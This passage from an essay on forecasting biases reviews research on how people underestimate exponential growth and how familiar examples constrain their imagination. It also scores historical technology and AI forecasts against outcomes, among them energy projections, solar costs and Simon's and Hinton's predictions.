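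Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, judged the 1975 study "seriously flawed", an example of how easily experienced researchers can themselves underestimate exponential growth. The exact values of β may therefore be unreliable. Later researchers have found the bias with other methods, though, so the evidence for it no longer depends on that study.

Some of that evidence comes from *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, in which Lammers and colleagues asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days in March 2020. On average, people guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their estimates formed almost a straight line. They underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. The five days were already over when people answered, so a reluctance to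 imagine a different future cannot explain why they misjudged the shape of the growth.

### Linear and logarithmic scales

Part of the bias may come from how graphs display growth. The table below shows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles each period. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis.

| Period | Value | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
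|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% | 50% |
| 8 | 256 | 25% | 80% |
| 9 | 512 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% | 100% |

Halfway through, the quantity has completed five of its ten doublings but is still near the bottom of the linear graph. Someone who sees the value rise from 16 to 32 in period 5, and expects the same increase in each of the next five periods, will forecast 112 for period 10. The true value will be 1,024, so their logarithmic k is 0.36. On a logarithmic graph, they could reach the correct forecast by extending a straight line.

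Experiments broadly confirm that logarithmic graphs help people forecast exponential growth. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people made forecasts from 20 graphs each during the pandemic. They underestimated growth most when the scale was linear and the epidemic was further advanced. Their forecasts from logarithmic graphs could be close to the correct value.

The benefit depends on whether people can read the axis. *Is my visualization better than yours* reports that people underestimated growth on a linear scale but overestimated it on a logarithmic one. They also tended to read the small marks between the labelled values as equal steps. On a logarithmic axis, the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 is about 316, but someone who reads the axis as linear will say 550. People in the linear condition answered about 90% of the simple questions correctly, but about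 40% chose the wrong answer when they had to compare curves and predict future growth.

Stating growth as a doubling time can also help. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, one group learned that infections were growing by 26% a day and another that they were doubling every three days, which is almost the same rate. The correct answers correspond to 30 days of growth from 974 cases, or about ten doublings. People given the percentage had a median forecast of 15,000, while the correct answer was 999,253. People given the doubling time had a median forecast of 256,000, while the correct answer was 997,376. The logarithmic k, which is the forecast growth divided by the correct growth on a log scale, was about 0.39 in the first group and 0.80 in the second.

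Few people in the percentage group can have extended a straight line, because adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would have given only about 8,600 after 30 days, well below the median forecast of 15,000. Most people seem to have expected growth to speed up but greatly underestimated how much. METR reports growth in time horizons as doubling times, which may therefore help people who forecast from them, though two-thirds of the doubling-time group still showed the bias.

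### Why people misjudge compound growth

People seem to forecast falling quantities better than rising ones, though both should be equally hard if people were simply reluctant to move away from the latest value. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students 30 seconds to forecast each falling series. A series might fall from 22,026 to 403 over five years, making 3 the correct forecast for five years later. Among students who forecast a value, the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, much higher than the 0.20 reported for rising series, and the best quarter were close to correct. Most of the fall had already happened in the figures the students saw, and the answer had to lie between the last value and zero. They still tended to underestimate the decline, but the size of the remaining change clearly made a difference.

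Wagenaar and Timmers also found, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, that additional data can make forecasts worse. They showed 128 students the same growth as three, five or seven numbers, for example as 3, 20, 148 or as 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148. Students who saw three numbers gave forecasts about three times as high as students who saw seven, though still too low. Wagenaar and Timmers think that people judge growth from the differences between neighbouring numbers, which are smaller when the same growth is split into more steps. Someone who checks AI scores every month might therefore get a weaker impression of growth than someone who checks once a year. However, the students had only 20 seconds per problem, and an analyst can calculate the growth rate.

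Wagenaar and Timmers report that students in these experiments used the same growth factor, which was too small, whether they forecast one year at a time or jumped straight to the final year. The students seem to have applied a reasonable rule but underestimated the growth rate. This explanation fits the result better than the idea that they adjusted too little from the last value.

Gregory Jones proposed that people instead fit a simpler curve, such as one based on squares or cubes, which eventually grows more slowly than an exponential. His model predicts higher forecasts when people see more data points, whereas Wagenaar and Timmers found lower ones. But Jones (1984), in *Perception of inflation*, reanalysed Keren's food-price data and concluded that his model fitted them better. In both explanations people forecast too little growth, but they do so through different mental calculations.

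A more recent experiment suggests that the curve itself causes much of the difficulty. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue straight and exponential trends. Their forecasts for straight trends were precise and largely unbiased, but they underestimated noisy exponential ones. A general tendency to adjust too little should have affected both. However, Harvey and Reimers did find damping on straight lines, so this difference may depend on the slopes and on how people give their answers.

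### What the causes would mean for an AI forecast

Suppose an analyst looks at a graph of AI time horizons, which have been doubling every few months, and forecasts too low a value for next year. If she has misjudged the growth on the graph, telling her the doubling time should raise her forecast. If she understands the doubling time but expects progress to slow down, as most trends eventually do, telling her will barely change her forecast. She would need evidence about whether this trend is slowing. If she is anchored on the latest value, she should do better when she considers the trend before learning that value. She could also be making more than one of these errors.

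Experiments have shown that people with no special knowledge and only seconds or minutes to answer tend to underestimate steep and compounding growth. The participants were mostly students and online volunteers. A specialist can plot AI progress on a logarithmic axis or have a computer extend the trend, which should remove most errors of perception. But she still has to judge how long the trend will last, and expectations formed from other, slower trends could make her forecast too low.

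## Why imagined technologies resemble existing ones

Forecasters can extrapolate time horizons on a graph, but not the form AI will take in 2040 or what people will do with it. For those, they have to describe something that does not exist yet, and people's descriptions of such things tend to keep the typical features of things they already know. Psychologists call this tendency structured imagination, and much of their evidence comes from drawings of imaginary animals.

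### Animals from other planets

For *Structured Imagination* (1994), the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine and draw animals that might live on other planets. In a summary quoted in *Cultural Variations in Evaluation of Creative Work*, he wrote that "the majority of imagined creatures" had properties typical of animals on Earth, including matching left and right sides, sense organs, and appendages such as legs. In *The inadvertent use of prior knowledge in a generative cognitive task* (1999), Marsh, Ward and Landau describe the pattern as uniform and add that few creatures in a later experiment moved by jet propulsion or propeller, although people could easily have drawn them that way.

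Ward observed the same tendency in science fiction authors, who have far more practice at inventing creatures. In one experiment, he told people to use their wildest imagination and not to worry about whether others would believe in the animal. They still drew symmetrical creatures with sense organs and appendages, so a wish to seem realistic does not explain the tendency either.

In *Task Demands and Generative Thinking*, Ward and Sifonis (1997) asked one group to invent alien animals and a second group to make theirs as wildly different from Earth animals as possible. Both groups were equally likely to draw symmetrical creatures with standard senses and appendages. The second group mostly varied the details, such as the number of sense organs. The researchers asked another group to imagine "things" that might live on another planet, without initially requesting animals or drawings. These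 participants were significantly more likely to leave out the standard senses and appendages, but 75% of them still included these features.

The looser instructions therefore changed the basic form of some creatures, which the request for wild differences had not done. The wording of questions about AI may limit answers in a similar way, since someone asked to describe the AI assistants of 2040 has to describe an assistant, however original they try to be.

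*The Role of Imagination in Exemplar Generation* takes this objection further. It argues that the materials used in experiments on structured imagination bring familiar examples to mind, and it uses a category of abstract shapes instead. A person asked to draw an animal will reasonably draw something other people would recognise as one, so part of the resemblance to real animals comes from the request.

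Resemblance to existing things is not always a mistake. Nobody knows what lives on other planets, but animals there might have eyes, since eyes are useful wherever there is light. Someone in 1870 who predicted that motor cars would look much like carriages without horses would have been right for a while. Ward's experiments show where people get their ideas but don't test whether those ideas are correct.

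Language models have a weaker form of the same tendency. *AlienBench* (2026) repeated Ward's task with ten models and used a panel of language models to score how far each creature departed from typical Earth life. Most models still reused Earth-like features, but their average scores ranged from 2.16 to 6.88, compared with 1.93 for people. Descriptions also score low on any feature they don't mention, so part of the gap could be due to people writing less.

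### Starting from a familiar example

Ward's explanation is that most people take the path of least resistance, recalling a specific example, such as a dog, and changing some of its features. Features they do not think to change stay the same. He later found that the animals people think of most readily are also the ones they most often report using as models. People also drew more human-looking extraterrestrials when told the creatures had a typically human quality such as intelligence, which may be relevant to how people picture AI.

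This process resembles anchoring and adjustment, because people start from something familiar and move away from it. But unlike a number, which can only go up or down, an imagined object has many features, so a person can change one radically while leaving the others alone. For example, someone might imagine an AI system that can run a company and still picture its owner typing questions into a box.

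According to *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), people who told Ward that they had started from particular Earth animals drew less innovative creatures than others did. The starting point may not have caused the difference, because less creative people might be more likely both to start from a familiar animal and to draw something ordinary.

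Smith and colleagues tested for a causal effect by supplying the examples themselves. In their first experiment, 94 students had 20 minutes to invent as many new toys as they could, and another 20 minutes to invent creatures for a planet like Earth. Before each task, some students looked at three examples for 90 seconds. The example toys all used a ball and electronics and involved a lot of physical activity, and the creatures all had four legs, antennae and a tail.

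Students who had seen the examples put a ball in 31% of their toys and a tail on 37% of their creatures, compared with 11% and 15% for the other students. Both groups produced about three designs per task, so seeing the examples did not reduce how much students invented. In a second experiment, a 23-minute delay between the examples and the task did not significantly weaken the effect.

The students might have assumed that they were supposed to imitate the examples, so in a third experiment Smith and colleagues gave four groups of 20 students different instructions. The table shows, for each feature, the average share of a student's creatures that had it.

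| Group | Antennae | Tail | Four legs | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 20% | 16% | 13% | 16% |
| Examples, no extra instruction | 21% | 34% | 20% | 25% |
| Examples, told to be different | 23% | 53% | 22% | 33% |
| Examples, told to be similar | 31% | 62% | 39% | 44% |

Students who were told that such examples restrict creativity, and that they should avoid this, used the features at least as often as students who were told nothing. Students told to be similar to the examples used them more often, which suggests that the others had not been copying on purpose. With only 20 students in each group, the individual comparisons are uncertain, and the difference between the first two rows was only marginally significant. But *How Examples May (and May Not) Constrain Creativity* (Marsh, 1996) reports the same kind of copying in three more experiments.

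These experiments resemble the test for present-anchoring in which researchers randomise the starting value. The features were arbitrary, so seeing them gave participants no reason to think that a good alien should have a tail. The effect was limited, since most of the creatures in the first experiment had no tail even when the examples did.

Professional experience does not remove the effect. Smith and colleagues describe *Design Fixation* (1991), in which Jansson and Smith asked engineering students and professional designers to design products such as a spill-proof cup or a measuring cup for blind people. Those who had seen an example were more likely to reuse its features, including unsuitable ones and ones they had been told to avoid. They also tended to repeat its omissions, so when the example measuring cup had no overflow device, their designs often lacked one too. Similarly, someone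 who has just tried a chatbot that forgets each conversation might design a future AI system without memory and not notice that they had made a choice.

People can copy features of examples even when they know which features to avoid. Marsh and colleagues taught people invented words that followed hidden patterns. For instance, the words for fruits all had three letters and ended in D. People then made up their own words, with strict instructions not to copy any aspect of the examples. Their words still tended to follow the patterns, even though they could list the features they were supposed to avoid.

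Smith, in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas*, attributes such results partly to how memory works. Recalling something makes it easier to recall again, which makes the alternatives harder to recall. In a group, other people's suggestions can have the same effect as an organiser's examples. Marsh and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which groups suggested ways to improve their university or reduce traffic accidents. A week later, about 20% of the ideas offered as new had already come up in the first session. The same people rarely made this mistake when shown the old ideas and asked who had suggested them.

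The organisers of a futures workshop can only demonstrate technology that already exists, so their examples will usually be current products or prototypes, which can pull participants' designs towards the present. In principle, strange examples should make the designs stranger.

### Designing technology after trying ChatGPT

*Older Adults Imagining Future Technologies in Participatory Design Workshops* (Zhao, Kelly and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops with 16 Australians aged 67 to 84, all living independently. In the first workshop, participants listed activities that gave their lives meaning, without having to think about technology. In the second, they toured a Barcelona street in virtual reality, drew lines in the air with an augmented-reality headset, asked ChatGPT questions, and watched videos of a voice assistant, a companion robot and an interactive table. One stated aim of this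 second session was to inspire the design workshop that followed.

ChatGPT impressed the participants. It wrote a story about a murdered village baker in less than a minute, and one participant wanted to read the book. Yet they mostly suggested using AI for everyday computer tasks, such as turning a PDF into a Word document, setting up a laptop or translating a text. The researchers had asked how these technologies could be useful in later life, so the practical answers are unsurprising.

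Twelve people came to the design workshop. Working in groups of three, each on a topic chosen from the researchers' list, they produced five main designs:

- an app that shows how a planned garden will look as it grows;
- a better version of Zoom for group activities, with AI co-hosts and a yoga mat containing sensors;
- a voice-controlled cooktop that turns itself off;
- a box with seven buttons for controlling the home and calling for help;
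- a voice-operated system for controlling televisions, radios and computers and for calling relatives.

Each of these designs is a familiar kind of product with extra functions, though Zhao and colleagues did not score them for novelty. The most advanced feature was probably a voice assistant that would understand what its user meant, since one participant complained that existing assistants kept replying they did not understand.

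The demonstrations cannot explain all of this. VR was new to every participant and amazed most of them, but it appeared only as an option in the Zoom design. The first two workshops included little discussion of voice control beyond the video of the voice assistant, yet it became a feature of most designs. Some of the models came from participants' memories. One woman traced the box with buttons to old English houses, where a board of bells showed servants which room to go to. A man who worked as a radio broadcaster said voice was "the obvious solution" because so much of what he did involved it. Both accounts fit Ward's idea that people start from a familiar example and modify it.

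The broadcaster also said he had been thinking about his life in 20 years, when arthritis could stop him using a keyboard or a phone. He had imagined a large change in his own body, but his solution was an improved version of a technology he already knew. He was solving a problem that mattered to him, and nobody had asked him to predict what would be on sale by then, so his solution doesn't show that he expected technology to stay the same.

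### How the brief shapes the vision

The brief had an even more direct influence in a study by Kubota, Maruya and colleagues (2026), *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops*. In September 2025, 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum, seven of them of primary-school age, imagined future cities in eight small groups. Each session began with 35 minutes of demonstrations of digital signage (electronic displays in public places). Participants then spent 15 minutes comparing signage with familiar technologies and 30 minutes imagining the future city. For this last part, they received photographs of present-day places and a worksheet about possible uses of signage, then a ready-made AI image of a future city full of displays. One participant asked whether they were supposed to imagine a city in which signage was used.

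Their ideas included roads that change colour to direct traffic, trees that play music and displays on clouds. These go well beyond ordinary advertising screens, but nearly all are still displays, as the brief required. A count of references to signage would therefore reflect the researchers' instructions, and would not show that people cannot imagine cities without it.

Kubota and colleagues labelled some descriptions in the discussions "futures continuous with present life", because they resembled or extended current lifestyles or technologies. They labelled others "futures different from present life", because speakers explicitly contrasted them with the present. But they do not report how often they used either label, so the study does not show which kind was more common. It also had no comparison group that worked without the demonstrations or AI images.

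The AI images were sometimes more futuristic than a group's ideas and sometimes more conventional. After each round of discussion, the facilitators turned the group's ideas into a prompt and showed everyone the resulting picture. One group's image included flying vehicles that nobody had suggested. Another group had imagined roads shared by many kinds of vehicles moving at different speeds, and an early image showed this. A later image contained mostly conventional cars, and the group did not mention the variety of vehicles in its final presentation, though it had never decided to drop the idea.

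After the workshop, participants rated how closely the ready-made and final images matched the future they had imagined, on a scale from −3 to +3. The ready-made image averaged 1.00 and the final one averaged 1.87. The better match is unsurprising because the final images included the groups' own ideas. But by the time participants gave these ratings, the pictures could already have changed their memory of what they had first imagined.

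In a controlled experiment cited by Kubota and colleagues, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues (2024) found that people using AI-generated images stayed closer to existing examples and produced fewer original ideas. Kubota and colleagues also cite research in which people rated AI images as more inspiring than ordinary image search results. People may therefore feel inspired by AI images while producing fewer original ideas.

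Some organisers try to move participants away from the present by giving them a future to start from. In *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond*, Wu, Yu and An (2022) asked 45 second-year university students in China to write stories about work in 2040. Each student chose one of two settings. In one, people and AI systems compete ever harder for jobs, and companies build some AI only to win the competition. In the other, people earn money from the data they generate in daily life, even while asleep. The first setting came from the debate about excessive competition, especially in China's IT industry, and the second from discussion of personal data as a form of capital. If the students' stories resembled the China of 2022, these origins could be the reason.

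Twenty of the students also used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to continue their stories. It produced five passages for each prompt, often messy and unexpected, and Wu and colleagues concluded that working with them could make the writing richer and more creative. An example that makes little sense may be harder to copy than a polished one, which could help explain why it stimulates ideas. However, the students who used GPT-2 had volunteered separately and already had private access to Google services, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The researchers also rated the stories' quality rather than their distance from present-day technology.

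Wu and colleagues observe that non-designers find it especially hard to imagine beyond their daily experience. Organisers often respond with film clips, invented products or "what if" questions. They can also use backcasting, in which people start by describing a future state and then reason backwards to the present. But people can end up copying any of these aids, and their visions may then resemble the organisers' idea of the future instead of the present.

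### Wishes and forecasts

People may also describe a familiar future because they would like to live in it. One group in the Japanese workshop proposed putting displays on bridges, guardrails and road surfaces, but disliked the resulting image. One person thought the city looked too artificial and said that constant flashing would be exhausting. Another thought it looked like a high-crime area. A third would not want to go there, but could imagine some designers wanting to display information everywhere. The group's final image had fewer signs and more attractive scenery.

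That final image looks closer to a present-day city than the earlier one. The group had imagined a more unusual city and rejected it, and at least one of them thought that some designers might still want it. A researcher who saw only the final image might wrongly conclude that the group had failed to imagine much change. Structured imagination cannot explain the revision, because the group already had the more unusual city in front of them.

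Zhao and colleagues explain the older adults' designs similarly, using continuity theory, which holds that people adapt to ageing by keeping up familiar activities and skills. Participants complained about software updates that moved or removed functions, and said they wanted "old things to continue to work". They were also curious about new technology, and Zhao and colleagues stress that wanting continuity is not the same as resisting change. An older person could want a safer cooktop for 2040 while expecting most people to have robot cooks by then. Only the expectation would be a forecast, and the workshop did not ask for forecasts.

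Most workshop visions describe what participants would like or develop an idea someone else gave them, so they do not count as present-anchored forecasts. The laboratory experiments do show that familiar examples can limit what people think of, even when they try to be original. People cannot assign a probability to a possibility that never occurs to them, but we do not know how often this happens when they make forecasts about AI.

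Few studies, even recent ones, measure how far people's visions of AI depart from existing technology, and none of these three workshops reports such a measurement. A good test would randomly vary what participants see first, as Smith and colleagues did, and ask them separately what they want and what they expect. Researchers would also need to decide in advance which features count as familiar. Tests with alien creatures check for symmetry, two eyes and four limbs, and *AlienBench* suggests that its scoring method could work for other tasks with known defaults. For AI, the familiar features might include a single user, a chat window and a system that waits for instructions. A high score would show that a vision was unusual, but not that it was accurate.

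## What earlier technology forecasts got wrong

We can check old technology forecasts against what happened, which we can't do with drawings of alien animals. Researchers who have scored long lists of these forecasts have often found that they predicted too much change, with inventions arriving late or never. If present-anchoring were the forecasters' main weakness, they should usually have predicted too little. But many who predicted too much were also extending the conditions of their own time, so we can't tell from a count of high and low guesses whether the present misled them.

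### Assumption drag

In *Forecasting* (1978), the political scientist William Ascher examined fifty years of expert forecasts about population, the economy, energy, transport and technology. He used the term "assumption drag" for forecasters' continued reliance on outdated core assumptions. In the US population forecasts he evaluated, for example, most of the error came from assumptions about births.

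Births per 1,000 American women of childbearing age jumped from 85.9 in 1945 to 101.9 in 1946, peaked at 122.7 in 1957, and fell to 65.2 by 1976. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections*, a study by Bureau staff, compares 17 of the Bureau's forecasts with what happened. The forecast with a base year of 1947 put population growth five years later at about half its true rate. The Bureau kept underestimating growth until the mid-1950s. After the boom peaked, it overestimated growth until the early 1970s.

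A turning point is hard to recognise at first. A demographer who sees births jump after a war may reasonably suspect that couples are having children they had postponed, and that the old rate will soon return. That assumption becomes harder to defend each year the new rate lasts.

Bureau staff also tested a no-change forecast, which assumed that the latest growth rate would continue. Five years ahead, its typical error was 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.30 for the official forecasts, so the official forecasters would have done better, on average, by staying closer to the present. In the late 1940s they seem to have been attached to an earlier period of low birth rates, which is not quite present-anchoring. Twenty years ahead, the no-change forecast did slightly worse than the official ones, with an error of 0.46 points against 0.43. Assuming no change did not help in the 1930s either.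 According to the Council on Contemporary Families' *Don't Panic*, experts then assumed fertility would stay roughly constant, and so missed the baby boom entirely.

### When the current pace continues too long

For several decades before the Arab oil embargo of 1973, US energy use rose in step with economic output, and many forecasters expected both to keep growing as they had. In *What Can History Teach Us?*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared those forecasts with the 103 exajoules (EJ, a unit of energy) that the country used in 2000.

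| Forecast | Predicted use in 2000 | Excess over actual use |
|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, 1963 (medium projection) | 141 EJ | 37% |
| Dupree and West, before the embargo | 201 EJ | 95% |
| Dupree, 1975 | 172 EJ | 67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 EJ | 63% |

Dupree and West, who made the last official forecast before the embargo, assumed that energy use would grow 3.6% a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades. They can't fairly be blamed for not foreseeing the embargo or the drive for efficiency that followed, but later forecasters have less of an excuse. Dupree's 1975 revision took account of higher prices and new policies, yet removed only 29 of the 98 exajoules by which the original forecast was too high.

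Hudson and Jorgenson assumed oil and electricity prices close to the actual prices in 2000 but still forecast far too much energy use, so they must have misjudged how people would respond to prices. Craig and colleagues cite an argument that economic models of this kind failed because they could not represent new technology developed in response to economic pressures. The equations were based on historical data, so the forecasts assumed that people would keep the habits of previous decades.

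Hans Landsberg, lead author of the 1963 study, later wrote that a forecaster is "a captive of the time of writing or calculating". The study's forecast of energy use in 1980 was almost exactly right, but only because use grew faster than he expected before the embargo and more slowly afterwards. Its forecast for 2000 was more than a third too high.

These forecasters predicted too much change because they stayed close to the present pace. Attachment to the present can make a forecast too high or too low, depending on what the forecaster holds constant and what happens to the trend. A forecaster who holds the growth rate constant will be too high if growth slows, while one who holds the level constant will be too low if growth continues.

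### The enthusiasms of the 1960s

Steven Schnaars, a marketing professor, collected forecasts from business magazines, corporate studies and futurists for his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. *Flawed Forecasts*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, reports that only about 20% of them were accurate. Most of the failed forecasts were too optimistic, and Schnaars advised forecasters to avoid "falling in love with the underlying technology". He also recommended that planners assume the future will resemble the present, which is almost the opposite of warning against present-anchoring.

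However, the forecasters' optimism reflected its time. Woudhuysen's *Back to the future again*, another review of the book, describes the 1960s as dominated by the "can do" allure of the Apollo moon programme. Forecasters who had watched rockets and nuclear power develop within a few years could easily believe that other technologies would move as fast. They treated an unusual period as normal, as the energy forecasters had done with post-war growth.

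Visitors to the 1964 World's Fair marvelled at AT&T's Picturephone, a desktop telephone with a screen, according to passages from Schnaars's book collected in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*. Forecasters expected 100,000 to be in use by 1975, and a 1969 study for AT&T predicted 3 million by 1985. Customers saw the price and decided that an ordinary telephone was good enough. Video calls did eventually become common, mostly on computers and mobile phones that people had bought for other reasons. The forecasters expected demand too soon. They were also too conservative about the product's form, imagining a telephone with something added, much as people in Ward's experiments modified a familiar animal.

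A forecast can also fail on timing alone. In 1968 businesses were using about 4,000 fax machines for correspondence, and one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. Sales reached nearly 300,000 only in 1987, after the machines had become much faster and cheaper. The prediction would have seemed absurd to a researcher scoring it in 1975, but by 1990 it might have seemed merely premature.

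### Scoring the forecasts one by one

The best-documented scoring of a single list of forecasts covers *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast independently on a scale from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a ridiculous one), with 3 for a prediction that had not happened yet but still might. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

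The top-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining, which drew heavily on the nuclear optimism of the time.

Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their main list. That wording may have been loose, but Muehlhauser found further evidence of their confidence in a shorter list of "less likely" innovations. They gave these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which means probabilities from 17% to 83%. This implies that they gave anything on the main list more than an 83% chance.

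Accuracy varied greatly by field. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes this success to sustained trends, already visible in 1967, towards greater capability and lower cost. Schnaars also treated computing as the exception to his rule. In 1962, for example, the computer pioneer John Mauchly predicted that businesspeople would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s. His prediction was somewhat early, but far closer than a prediction that computers would remain the size of a room.

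Kott and Perconti (2018) found a similar difference in forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020. Expert assessors judged the forecasts quite accurate overall, and more accurate about gathering and processing information than about physical effects. These results are evidence against the idea that forecasters are generally unable to imagine change. When a technology was improving steadily, at least some of them correctly projected the trend decades ahead.

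Fye and colleagues (2013) compared many technology forecasts with outcomes, focusing on timing. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave more accurate dates than expert opinion. If present-anchoring were the dominant error, events would have tended to arrive earlier than predicted, but in this sample they did not.

### Solar power

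Solar power is probably the best-known case of experts expecting too little change. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler writes that almost no one foresaw the exponential fall in its price since the late 2000s. According to an article on the website illuminem, Mengzhu Xiao and colleagues compared 22 scenario studies and found that all of them expected solar electricity to get cheaper, yet 21 of them assumed costs for 2050 that were above the prices developers were already bidding in auctions. Auction prices may be lower than typical costs because they come partly from sunny sites with cheap finance, but a forecast for 2050 should still allow for thirty years of improvement.

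A simple alternative is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

C = C₀ × (Q / Q₀)^(−b)

C₀ and Q₀ are today's cost and cumulative production, C and Q are the future values, and b determines how fast the cost falls. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%, so that b is about 0.32. If cumulative production grows tenfold, which is about 3.3 doublings, the cost falls to 48% of its starting value. A forecaster who expects only fourfold growth will predict 64%, even with the correct value of b. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, so a forecaster who expects costs to stay high will underestimate production, and the two errors reinforce each other.

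Official projections of solar deployment were anchored to the present. For years, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed annual installations staying near their then-current level or growing slowly, while actual installations rose quickly. The scenarios describe what would happen under stated policies, but many readers treated them as forecasts. Governments also repeatedly strengthened those policies.

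The IEA's forecasts erred in both directions. AEI's *Hits and Misses* notes that the IEA's scenarios from 2006 to 2008 projected a massive increase in electricity from coal. Coal power was then expanding rapidly, especially in China, but its later growth fell well short of those projections. The IEA thus overestimated a large industry that slowed, after underestimating a small one that kept growing. Too much trust in current conditions might explain both errors, but a general reluctance to predict change cannot.

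In *PNAS*, Meng and colleagues (2021) made a more direct comparison for costs. They checked forecasts from experts and from simple statistical models against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models used only earlier data and extended either the yearly fall in cost or the relationship between cost and cumulative production. The models' central forecasts were closer to the real costs than the experts' were, and their uncertainty ranges contained the real cost much more often. This is good evidence that the experts made too little use of what was already known.

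However, the models also predicted too little progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that new policies and market forces had changed the energy sector in ways that earlier data could not show. The experts therefore probably erred partly because they could not foresee these changes. The comparison does not show whether they were anchored on current costs or expected the trend to slow for reasons that seemed good at the time.

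Nuclear power shows why that caution could be reasonable. In 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission published a report that combined historic growth in electricity demand with optimistic cost estimates for nuclear plants. Craig and colleagues say the report was designed to promote the plants. Costs did not fall as predicted, and orders for new plants had vanished by the 1980s. Entrants in the 2022 forecasting tournament also expected hydrogen to become cheaper than it did. An energy analyst in 2005 did not know whether solar would keep getting cheaper, as computer chips had, or fall short of cost forecasts, as nuclear reactors had, though solar's long record of falling costs strongly suggested it would keep getting cheaper.

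### Early forecasts about AI

AI researchers made some of the most famous overpredictions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They were nowhere near this in 1985. Simon had helped write programs that proved theorems in logic, which had seemed to require high intelligence, and progress had been quick. He could not have known how much harder it would be to give machines common sense or the ability to recognise ordinary objects.

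Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the date of the prediction, whether the forecaster was writing in the 1960s or the 2000s. Experts' predictions were similar to everyone else's. This pattern suggests that people counted forward from the present and stopped too soon, as in LeBoeuf and Shafir's experiments. It could also arise because someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to publish a prediction than someone who expects it in 200.

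In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most modern AI), said hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss. The number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there is still a shortage.

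Those figures show that the advice about training was wrong, but they are weaker evidence about the prediction itself, which was about performance. Software might read certain scans better than a radiologist without being able to do the whole job, and a hospital might keep its radiologists for legal or practical reasons. If Hinton had given separate probabilities for accuracy on a defined set of scans and for employment in 2021, we could say more precisely where he went wrong. He made the prediction soon after rapid progress in image recognition, so he may have relied too much on the part of the job that computers were getting better at.

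### Which forecasts get checked

Anyone can list foolish predictions to show that forecasters were too cautious, or that they were too bold. Berkeley Lab's *EETD energy forecasting* reports that George Westinghouse, who invented the compressed-air train brake, thought trains would probably never exceed 30 miles per hour. Turchin cites a 1951 prediction of a personal helicopter small enough to land on a lawn, but adds that other old predictions succeeded just as spectacularly as this one failed. People remember such cases because the outcomes now seem obvious, so they are weak evidence of how often forecasters made each kind of mistake.

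Systematic scoring of forecasts is too rare. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) complain in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* that forecasters seldom look back at their own work. Even when researchers score a whole list, the result depends on what the list contains. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they expected, so Albright's hit rate reflects false alarms on the list but not important innovations missing from it. A survey of predicted inventions will therefore tend to find too much optimism, while a survey of surprises will tend to find too little. Schnaars also used *The Year 2000* as a source, so his results and Albright's are not fully independent. AI Forecast Ledger selects the "loudest public predictions" about AI, and only one of the five it has settled came true, though a sample of quieter predictions might have done better.

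Vague wording also makes the forecasts hard to score. One of Kahn and Wiener's was "New techniques for keeping physically fit and/or acquiring physical skills", and Albright's judges disagreed about it more than about most others. A generous judge could count almost any new exercise class as a success. There is also no record of what other informed people expected in 1967, and Muehlhauser points out that without one we can't tell whether a correct forecast required insight or was already obvious. How good a 45% hit rate is depends on how likely the forecasts seemed at the time.

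### The pattern that survives

Forecasters tend to keep assumptions from their own period for too long, including assumptions about growth rates, consumer demand and the form a product will take. These assumptions can lead them to predict too much technological change or too little, and the historical record does not support a general rule that they predict too little. They seem most likely to predict too little when a technology's cost or performance improves steadily for decades, especially when experts rely on judgement instead of extending the trend. They often predict too much when they name a particular product and expect people to adopt it soon.

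Gwern's *Technology Forecasting* offers one reason steady improvement might surprise sceptics. They often assume that a technology will keep its present components, so an obstacle to one component looks like an obstacle to the whole technology. But engineers can try another route, as they did when they replaced vacuum tubes with transistors. If each of five independent routes to a goal has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real routes often share obstacles, which would lower this figure.

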